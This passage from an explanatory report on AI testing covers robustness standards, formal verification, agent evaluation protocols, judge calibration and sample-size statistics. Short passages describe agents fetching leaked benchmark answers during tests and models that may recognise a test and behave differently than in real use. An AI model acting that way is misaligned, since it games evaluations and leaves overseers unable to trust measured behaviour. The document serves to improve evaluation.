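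One photograph for each case is not enough to test an AI model either. The melanoma tool misses a tenth of melanomas even in ordinary conditions, so a single miss is almost no evidence that the combination of conditions caused it. Testing 200 melanomas for each of 30 cases would take 6,000 melanoma photographs, 30 times as many as the original test contained. The developer can create some conditions, such as blur, by altering existing photographs, but can't convincingly turn a young patient into an old one.

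Code coverage, another common measure, is the share of a program's instructions that run during testing. It works for the ordinary software around a model but is of little use for testing the model itself. A neural network performs nearly the same calculations for every photograph, so testing it on one photograph can run almost all the code.

Researchers therefore tried counting neurons, the small processing elements that make up a neural network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen level for at least one test input. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepXplore* (2017), which searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made several similar networks disagree. The search found thousands of errors, but this did not show that coverage was responsible, because searching for disagreement could also have found them.

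Later experiments weakened the case for neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that generating tests to increase coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that methods guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than methods that calculate which input changes are most likely to cause an error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this on a larger model and sharper images. Neuron coverage may still reveal that a set of tests is very narrow, but this evidence gives little reason to use it as an acceptance criterion. For example, a developer could reach 95 per cent coverage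 without learning whether the tool misses melanomas on dark skin.

### Three ways to assess robustness

ISO/IEC (2021), a Technical Report that forms the first part of the 24029 series on neural networks, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No test can cover every circumstance, so a usable requirement has to name the changes that matter. The report compares three groups of methods for assessing robustness.

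| Method | Question | Use with the melanoma tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | How much does measured performance change under new conditions? | Compare sensitivity on sharp and blurred photographs | The result depends on the photographs in the sample |
| Formal | Does a property hold for every input in a defined set? | Prove that no small change to a photograph alters the verdict | It needs heavy computation and may give no answer |
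| Empirical | Is the behaviour satisfactory in the situations observed? | Let doctors use the tool for a month and have specialists review the cases | Other reviewers might reach a different judgement |

ISO/IEC notes that evaluators usually combine test methods, because each captures only part of robustness. Part 2 of the series, published in 2023, is a full International Standard on formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and ISO/IEC lists its enquiry vote as closed.

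Under the draft of part 3, a developer has to state the intended domain of use, the changes the system should withstand and the threshold for success. The developer tests each change separately where possible, and then tests meaningful combinations of changes. The draft doesn't specify which combinations are meaningful, but pairwise testing would be one way to choose them. The draft also distinguishes unusual cases inside the intended domain from cases outside it. For the melanoma tool, a slightly blurred dermatoscope image is inside the domain, while a phone photograph is outside it. A test on phone photographs can show doctors what would happen if they ignored the instructions, but phones wouldn't become an intended use even if the tool passed.

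A statistical test can measure the drop in performance or count how many individual answers change, and the two can give different results. Suppose rotating the photographs makes the melanoma tool miss 10 melanomas it had flagged and flag 10 it had missed. It still flags 180 of the 200 patients with melanoma, so its sensitivity stays at 0.90, but its answer has changed for 20 of the 200. The requirement should limit both the drop in sensitivity and the number of changed answers if doctors need an answer that doesn't depend on how they hold the camera.

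ISO/IEC sets no values for these thresholds but requires developers to set them before the assessment and justify them. However, a developer who sets no threshold at the beginning can define one during development, based on baseline performance, and could choose a figure the system already meets. Similarly, under the workflow in part 1, evaluators may modify the metrics after a system fails. This is sensible when a metric was wrong, but it could also be used to turn a failure into a pass. A standard could close both loopholes by requiring developers to report the original threshold and every later change.

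### What a formal proof establishes

Formal methods begin with an exact statement of the property. Let *f*(*x*) be the tool's verdict on a photograph *x*. The tool is locally robust at *x*, within a distance ε, if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ such that ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the two photographs, often measured as the largest change in any single pixel value. If values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, every value may rise or fall by up to 2, a difference that people can hardly see.

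A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value can take five levels, there are 5 to the power of 150,528 versions of the photograph, a number with more than 105,000 digits. A proof covers every version, whereas testing a million would leave practically all of them untested.

The simplest proofs calculate the range of possible results. Suppose a tiny network computes 2*a* − *b* from two inputs and flags a lesion if the result is above 0.5. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the result is 0.9. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the verdict can't change. If each can change by up to 0.2, the result can fall to 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5 is a counterexample.

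In larger networks, proof programs often pass ranges of possible values from layer to layer, and the ranges become too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy *a* and the next one subtracts them, so the result is always zero. If *a* can vary by 0.1 in either direction, a program that treats the neurons separately calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2. It may then fail to prove a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this error but take longer, and ISO/IEC warns in the draft on verification and validation analysis that the verification problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A formal check can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, as ISO/IEC (2023) explains in part 2 of the robustness series. A requirement needs a rule for inconclusive cases, or a developer might count them as passes.

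Local robustness holds only around the photographs the developer checked. It also doesn't show that the verdict was right, because a tool can give the same wrong verdict on a photograph of a melanoma and on every slightly altered copy. The choice of distance matters too, because turning a photograph by five degrees can change many pixels by far more than 2, so a proof for small pixel changes doesn't cover rotation. ISO/IEC uses rotation within five degrees as an example of a separate local property.

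Global properties hold for every valid input. They suit systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, whose inputs are physical quantities with known limits. They are harder to write for photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

How large a network formal methods can handle depends on the network's design and on how many of its inputs vary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems set for 13 proof programs. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the values a network adjusts during training) and about 150,000 inputs. The competition set 18 problems on it, with a total time limit of six hours, or an average of 20 minutes per problem. Vision transformers, image classifiers with an architecture related to that of language models,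 had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Some image-generating networks had as many as 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs varied.

These figures show the scale at which researchers now attempt proofs, but they don't mean that a program can prove any useful property of a network that size. Even a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, is about 50 times as large as VGGNet16. ISO/IEC also identifies the self-attention layers of transformers, which combine information from all parts of the input, as the hardest to verify. For now, a standard could reasonably call for formal proof for a small controller or a modest image classifier, but not for a leading chatbot.

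Proof programs can also be wrong. The competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after sampling the network's outputs. These results are not proofs, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound". Many proof methods also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, and Ladner and colleagues found no complete solution for cases very close to the boundary between two verdicts. Numerical precision can change when a developer moves a network to different hardware. In its draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC recommends that developers check whether such a move breaks the robustness thresholds, and a requirement for the melanoma tool could make that check compulsory for every device the developer sells it on.

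## What must be fixed before a language model or agent is tested?

A tester has many more settings to fix for a language model than for the melanoma tool, which takes a photograph and returns a verdict. Suppose the developer adds a referral assistant, which reads the tool's result, writes to the patient and books an appointment with a skin specialist. The assistant is an agent, a language model that works in a loop, choosing each step and using tools such as the clinic's booking system until it finishes the task. A report that it completed 80 of 100 test bookings means little without the instructions it was given, the number of attempts and the method of deciding whether a booking was correct.

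These operating choices make up the test protocol. NIST covers them in NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmarks that a computer can run and score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In early December, the news page of the NIST centre that wrote it still listed no final version.

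The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its own document in July 2026, its first guidance on best practice according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network builds on NIST's draft and writes for outside evaluators. Both documents are voluntary. The Network's guidance mainly covers models that answer questions, and it refers readers to other work for problems specific to agents.

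### Settings that change the score

| What to fix | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Two companies can serve the same model with different limits on the length of its input, or with less precise numbers inside it |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | "Always confirm the date with the patient" prevents wrong bookings but leaves some unfinished |
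| Wording and format of the task | The model may misread a request, or answer in a form that the grader rejects |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes the choice of each word more random |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning before an answer generally improves the result and costs more |
| Tools and internet access | A search engine can help with the task, or lead to the answer key |
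| Number of attempts and how to combine them | The best of five attempts beats the average of five |
| Effort spent on bringing out the best performance | Default settings can hide an ability that a better prompt reveals |
| Grader and rubric (the marking scheme) | A lenient grader raises scores, and may raise some models' scores more than others' |
| Refusals, time limits and crashes | The tester can count them as failures or leave them out |

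The last row raises the same problem as the photographs the melanoma tool rejects. If the referral assistant gets 70 of 100 bookings right, refuses 10 because its safeguards wrongly flag a medical letter as dangerous, and crashes on 5, its score is 70 per cent if those 15 count as failures and 82 per cent if they are excluded. The clinic should prefer the lower figure, since a patient whose booking the assistant refused still has no appointment.

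A crash can also be the tester's fault. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of the software its researchers used to run agents on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for general assistants. The agents had failed every task with an Excel file because the software lacked a component for opening one. A protocol should therefore state which crashes justify a repeat, and the tester should apply that rule before seeing the scores.

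Faults on the provider's side are harder to notice, because a badly configured model still responds but gives worse answers. The Network recommends running a few items first and comparing the results with those the developer or others have published. A large gap is a reason to investigate before paying for the full test.

### How much do wording, formats and faults matter?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these effects on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed one kind of condition at a time and calculated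 what share of its original accuracy each agent kept. The figures below come from Princeton's tracker.

| Change | Example | Share of accuracy kept, lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests | Abbreviations, typing errors and casual phrasing | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Different data and tool formats | "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Faults in tools and connections | A request times out or returns an error | 0.81 to 1.00 |

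An agent that scores 50 per cent with the original wording would score 38 per cent if it kept only 76 per cent of its accuracy. Many of the agents in the study differ by that much, so a tester who rewords the prompts between testing two agents could easily reverse their ranking.

The rewordings need checking because they can change a task's difficulty. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote them under instructions to preserve the meaning. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but its published rewording names France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Other rewordings may lose a detail and make a task harder. A standard that calls for this kind of test should require a person to compare at least a sample of the rewordings with the originals.

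The fault test was also milder than its 20 per cent fault rate suggests. The software disrupted 20 per cent of calls, but tried to recover each one up to three times, with chances of success of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. All three attempts fail in 10.5 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2 per cent of all calls ended in a lasting fault. This may partly explain why eight of the 15 agents lost almost no accuracy. A requirement to withstand a 20 per cent fault rate would be a poor one unless it also defined what happens after a fault.

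### The same conditions or the best conditions?

An evaluator comparing two models can give both the same prompt, settings and tools, or find the combination that works best for each. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent and model B 60 per cent with a shared prompt, but A scores 72 and B scores 78 after the evaluator tunes a prompt for each. A clinic that wants to swap models and keep its existing instructions should choose A, while a clinic willing to rewrite them should choose B. An evaluator testing whether a model could help criminals break into hospital computers needs the conditions under which the model performs best, because criminals will also look for prompts that work.

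The Network resolves part of this conflict by separating how answers are produced from how they are graded. The scoring criteria, rubric and grader should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, which the Network calls capability elicitation. A tester who skips this step may conclude that a model lacks an ability when the problem was a bad prompt.

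If each model can have a different prompt, the result depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into finding a good one. Comparing model A after three weeks of work on its prompt with model B after an afternoon would be unfair, even if both used "the best prompt found". A protocol could give each model the same budget, such as 20 prompts or 40 hours of work. This would still favour models the evaluator already knows well, but readers could see how much effort went into each score.

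A prompt can also score highest by luck, as a version of the melanoma tool could if the developer tuned and tested it on the same photographs. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 bookings, and each prompt gives the assistant a 60 per cent chance of success on every booking. On average, the best of the 20 will score over 70 per cent, although all are equally good. The Network describes tuning on the items that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

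Its remedy is to divide the items into three groups. The evaluator examines two to five items to see how the model behaves, uses 70 to 80 per cent to compare prompts and settings, and keeps the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With 100 bookings, that might mean 3, 75 and 22. Each of the final 22 would then be worth about 4.5 percentage points, so the score would be very rough. The Network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. For a small benchmark, I would use fewer items for tuning and accept a slightly worse prompt in return for a more trustworthy score.

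### Repeated runs and the reliability of agents

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most likely word every time, but its answers can still vary. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they process requests in batches of different sizes, and a small difference early in an answer can change everything after it. A single run therefore can't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task if it tried again.

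Suppose two referral assistants are both 60 per cent accurate. The first always completes the same 60 of 100 bookings and fails the other 40, while the second has a 60 per cent chance of completing each booking. If each gets five attempts and one success is enough, a measure known as pass@5, the first still scores 60 per cent and the second scores 99 per cent (1 − 0.4⁵). If all five attempts must succeed, the first again scores 60 per cent, but the second falls to 8 per cent (0.6⁵). The clinic could send the 40 bookings that the first assistant fails to a receptionist, but it would have to check every booking handled by the second.

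Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the overall figure is the average across tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Across the two benchmarks, the 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87. In an earlier version of the paper, a mistake in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and outside readers found it because the team had published the calculation.

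The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every run would score 0.5 on average over two runs and 0.2 over five, and would approach its true value of zero only after many more. A requirement such as "outcome consistency of at least 0.80" would therefore be easier to pass with fewer runs, so it has to specify how many are used. It also needs to set a minimum accuracy, because an agent that fails the same task every time counts as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completed only 20.5 per cent of the τ-bench tasks but had a consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page.

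The study covers two more aspects of reliability. For predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds at about 80 per cent of the tasks on which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Newer models are better calibrated. But an agent's average confidence can match its success rate even if it is no more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The researchers therefore also paired successes with failures and measured the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which got 80.0 per cent of tasks right, was at the bottom of that range, so a clinic could not rely on it to pass its doubtful bookings to a person.

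To assess safety, another language model checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as cancelling a booking without permission. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time but does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent.

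They conclude that over two years, large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of that contrast comes from the scales, because weak agents get credit for failing consistently and most agents were near the maximum on the format and fault tests. The researchers used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and acknowledge that other setups could give different profiles. The evidence that agents vary between runs is stronger than the evidence for any particular trend.

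In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same team asked NIST to add reliability to its draft. They point out that NIST presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want every protocol to include repeated runs, reworded prompts, injected faults and questions about the agent's confidence. They also want reports to distinguish agents whose work a person checks from agents that act alone, because 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for the first kind but too low for the second.

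The main objection is that five repeats and five rewordings mean ten runs of every task instead of one, which a small evaluator may not be able to afford for long agent tasks. A standard for agents that act alone should still require repeated runs, because nothing else distinguishes the two assistants in the example. The case for a single combined reliability score is much weaker, because buyers differ in how much each component matters to them.

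### Checking an automatic grader

A simple program can check the answers to some tasks. In τ-bench, the program compares the final database with the correct one, and in GAIA it looks for an exact match with a short answer. Neither method would work for the referral assistant's letters to patients, which can be good in many ways. Evaluators often have a second language model grade such texts against a rubric, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". The protocol must then fix the judge's version, prompt and settings as carefully as those of the model under test.

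Suppose the evaluator checks the judge against human judgements, as the Network recommends. The judge has passed 1,500 of 2,000 letters, or 75 per cent. The evaluator draws 200 letters at random, and doctors mark them with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's marks. The results might look like this:

| | Doctors pass | Doctors fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 130 | 16 |
| **Judge fails** | 4 | 50 |

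The judge and the doctors agree on 180 of the 200 letters, or 90 per cent, but the judge makes four times as many mistakes in the assistant's favour as against it. It passes 73 per cent of the sample, while the doctors pass 67 per cent, so it overstates the pass rate by 6 percentage points. Subtracting those 6 points from the 75 per cent pass rate for all letters gives an estimate of 69 per cent.

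This correction is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques that the Network suggests. In general,

corrected score = judge's average on all items − (judge's average − human average) on the sample.

When the judge mostly agrees with people, the estimate is more precise than the 67 per cent from the sample alone, because it also uses the other 1,800 letters. It doesn't correct individual marks, and it is unreliable if the sample is unrepresentative. The evaluator should repeat the check for each model in a comparison. A judge that favours long, polite letters could overrate one model by 6 points and score another accurately, which could rank the wrong model first.

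Doctors can disagree too, so at least two should mark some of the same letters. If they agree with each other on only 85 per cent of those letters, a judge that agrees with one of them on 85 per cent may be as good as a second doctor, or the rubric may be too vague for anyone to apply. Evaluators who change the rubric after seeing the disagreements should check the new version on fresh letters, for the same reason they shouldn't tune prompts on the final test items.

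### Leaked answers, faulty tests and models that recognise a test

If a test's answers have leaked, even a complete protocol can't make its results reliable. Providers of general-purpose AI models can follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Network notes that model evaluations under the code's safety and security chapter must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test. External validity means that the result also holds under real conditions, and reproducibility means that repeating the work gives similar results. These criteria have no numerical thresholds, so evaluators still have to decide what evidence would satisfy them.

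Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, undermines internal validity. If a model can solve 60 per cent of new problems but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 in a test, it will score about 68 per cent. Agents with internet access can also find answers during the test. Princeton researchers found that agents working on GAIA often went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The correct answer was also in a file that the agents could open. The team removed it and blocked the common sites, but couldn't turn off the internet because many GAIA tasks require browsing. If someone posts a copy on another site, agents could find the answers again.

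The test's answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 tasks than on the full set. Most agents also appeared better calibrated, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems, had both faults. A model has to repair a program, and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The two faults may partly cancel out in the total score, so a plausible score does not show that the benchmark is sound. They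 can also reinforce each other when models are compared. If a test accepts only the original programmer's repair, a model that has memorised that repair will beat one that finds another good solution. Human programmers had screened the 500 problems before release, so a standard that only required human review would not have prevented these faults.

Keeping test data secret, or sequestered, gives some protection. In July 2026, NIST announced Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that measures models on data their developers haven't seen. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, as Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. Participation is voluntary, and NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.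 NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

When test items are secret, outsiders can't check them for errors like those in τ-bench and have to trust the organisation that holds them. Secrecy can also be lost if a developer runs its model on its own servers during a test, because every question passes through those servers. A protocol for sequestered data should therefore specify who may see the questions, how long the developer may keep them and when the tester will replace them.

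Models may also recognise that they are in a test. The agents that went straight to copies of GAIA's answers must have identified the benchmark. Princeton's researchers found and removed an obvious clue, the benchmark's name in the paths of files that the agents had to open. Other clues are harder to remove, such as an invented patient with an unlikely history or a request that is neater than a busy clinic would write.

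A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and unlike looking up answers, this may leave no trace in the record of a run. The referral assistant might confirm every date with the patient during a test but skip that step in a real clinic, and the test result would then lack external validity. The Network advises evaluators to search the records for remarks in which a model mentions being tested, and to report them with the score. It adds that a model can detect a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this remains an open research problem. The clinic could compare how often the assistant confirms dates in the test and in its first few hundred real bookings.

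## How many test cases are enough, and how should the result be reported?

A clinic that checks a few hundred bookings, or a developer that tests the melanoma tool on a few thousand photographs, tests only a sample of the cases the system will handle. Another sample would give a slightly different score. If a small test contains 100 melanomas and the tool flags 92, its measured sensitivity is above the required 0.90. But a tool that catches only 88 per cent of melanomas overall would flag at least 92 of the 100 in about one test in seven.

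### An interval around the score

A confidence interval is a range of true values that fit the result. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 tests. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives Wilson's formula for a share such as sensitivity:

( *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

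Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of melanomas, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 100:

- The middle of the interval is (0.92 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.904.
- Half its width is 1.96 × √(0.000736 + 0.000096) / 1.0384 = 0.054.
- The interval runs from 0.85 to 0.96.

The test therefore doesn't show whether sensitivity is at least 0.90. Doubling the sample narrows the interval less than people expect. In the full test, the system flagged 180 of 200 melanomas, which gives an interval from 0.85 to 0.93.

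A simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is more common but is unreliable when *p* is near 0 or 1. If a tool flags 30 of 30 melanomas, the formula gives an interval from 1 to 1, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. For very small samples or very few failures, NIST also describes an exact method based on the binomial distribution.

### Planning the number of melanomas

A test can pass a tool that isn't good enough or fail one that is. Before collecting any photographs, the developer has to decide how often each error may happen. Suppose a tool with a true sensitivity of 0.90 may pass at most 5 per cent of the time, so that a pass is good evidence of something better. A tool with a true sensitivity of 0.95 should pass at least 80 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this second figure the power of the test. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the formula:

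*n* ≥ ( ( *z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) )²

The limit *p*₀ is 0.90 and the hoped-for value *p*₁ is 0.95. For a one-sided 5 per cent error rate, *z*₁ is 1.645, and for 80 per cent power, *z*₂ is 0.842.

- The first term is 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.4935.
- The second is 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.1835.
- Their sum, 0.6770, divided by 0.05 is 13.54, and 13.54² is 183.3.

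The developer needs 184 melanomas. If 2 per cent of lesions are melanomas, getting that many takes 184 / 0.02 = 9,200 photographs. The tool must flag at least 173 of the 184 melanomas (94 per cent) to pass.

These figures are slightly too low because the formula replaces the binomial distribution with a smooth curve. The exact power is 79 per cent. NIST's handbook includes a correction that adds 1 / 0.05 = 20 cases, for a total of 204 melanomas and 10,200 photographs. Also, a sample of 9,200 photographs would contain 184 melanomas on average, so about half of such samples would have fewer. The developer could collect about 10,400 photographs, which would give a 95 per cent chance of at least 184 melanomas, or keep recruiting patients until it has 184.

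The expected sensitivity affects the number of test cases needed more than either correction does. If the tool's true sensitivity is 0.92 rather than 0.95, the same formula gives 1,303 melanomas, or about 65,000 photographs. A developer whose tool only just meets the limit may never be able to afford enough test cases to prove it.

At the other extreme, 29 melanomas are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a tool's sensitivity is above 0.90, provided the tool flags them all. A tool with a sensitivity of exactly 0.90 would do so less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). But a tool with a sensitivity of 0.95 would pass only 23 per cent of the time. A standard that fixes the confidence level but not the power lets developers run very small tests and rely on luck. If they can repeat a failed test, an inadequate tool becomes more likely to pass, which could harm patients.

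### When a test finds no failures

Some harms are so serious that testers hope to see none at all. Suppose the referral assistant writes 300 test letters and never sends one to the wrong patient. If the true chance of this mistake is *p*, the chance of 300 clean letters is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest *p* that leaves this chance at 5 per cent or more is the upper limit, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give it for any number of cases *n*:

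upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. For the 300 letters, the limit is 1 per cent. If a hospital group sends a million letters a year, a test of this size that finds no errors is compatible with 10,000 of them going to the wrong people.

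| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

One failure raises the first figure from 299 to 473, so a plan with no room for a failure is fragile.

Testing is practical for the cases at the top of the table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to test for a harm rate of 1 per cent. It also calculates that 138 harmless answers, with no harmful ones, double the odds in favour of a harm rate of 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, and that 458 multiply those odds by ten. For the cases at the bottom of the table, testing alone is not feasible when a person has to read the output.

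Evaluators can sometimes break a rare disaster into stages and test each one separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes this as multiplying the conditional probabilities of intermediate states, a method engineers call multilevel splitting. Suppose a letter reaches the wrong patient only if the assistant opens the wrong record, then overlooks the name, and then gets past the clinic's address check. About 300 trials of each stage without a failure, each starting from the point where the previous stage has failed, would put each probability below 1 in 100 and their product below 1 in a million. This takes 900 trials, while testing the whole sequence directly would take three million. However, confidence in all three limits together falls to about 85 per cent, and the tester has to create realistic versions of situations that almost never occur.

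The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of conditions in operation. The mismatch is worse with an attacker, who searches for the one request that works, so a failure rate over random requests means little. The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of the misdirected letters, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

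### Cases that belong together

All these formulas treat each case as independent. Photographs from one clinic share a camera and a referral policy, and questions written from one template share most of their difficulty. The tenth case from a group therefore adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if cases in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. If the 184 melanomas come from 23 practices with eight each, and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.35. The 184 melanomas are then worth only 136 independent ones, and the developer needs 249, or about 12,400 photographs. The same adjustment works for Wilson's formula, with the effective number of cases in place of *n*, as in *A note on Wilson coverage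 intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*.

The effect can be much larger for language models. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates and creates many versions of each by changing details such as the numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95 per cent intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

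On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, tasks from the same project were far less alike. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. Statistical corrections can estimate this loss of precision from the test results, but they need enough groups to compare. When all 40 tasks came from one project, the intervals Qiu corrected this way never contained the true score. The estimate can instead come from a small pilot or other systems' published results. Ordinary intervals that Qiu widened using ten earlier systems' results contained the true score 94 to 95 per cent of the time, even with a single project. The same results predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3 per cent, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. A standard should therefore set a minimum number of clinics, templates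 or projects as well as a minimum number of cases.

### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on each task shows how consistent it is, but five runs of 100 bookings are not 500 bookings. If *N* is the number of tasks and *R* the number of runs of each,

variance of the score = ( *B* + *W*/*R* ) / *N*,

where *B* reflects differences between tasks and *W* reflects variation between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only *W*/*R*, whereas more tasks shrink everything.

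*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts for 16 language models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs each under two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80 per cent of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 per cent for the median model and 23 per cent at most. Treating every run as a separate case produced intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher setting would probably make repetition more useful.

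Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs, which is enough to estimate *B* and *W*, then using the rest of the budget for new problems. This advice is for estimating an average score precisely. A clinic that wants to know whether an agent will repeat a success still needs repeated runs. For the melanoma tool, repeated runs add no information if it always gives the same verdict on the same photograph.

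### These questions, or questions like these?

The pooled intervals that were too narrow for new problems were also about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems tested. An evaluator therefore has to say whether a score is for the test problems or for new ones like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) makes this its central distinction. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that the set might have contained. If the melanoma tool always gives the same verdicts, its sensitivity on its 100 test melanomas is exactly 0.92, with no uncertainty. The interval from 0.85 to 0.96 is for its sensitivity on the future patients a clinic cares about.

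Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that other fields have used for decades. In a simple version,

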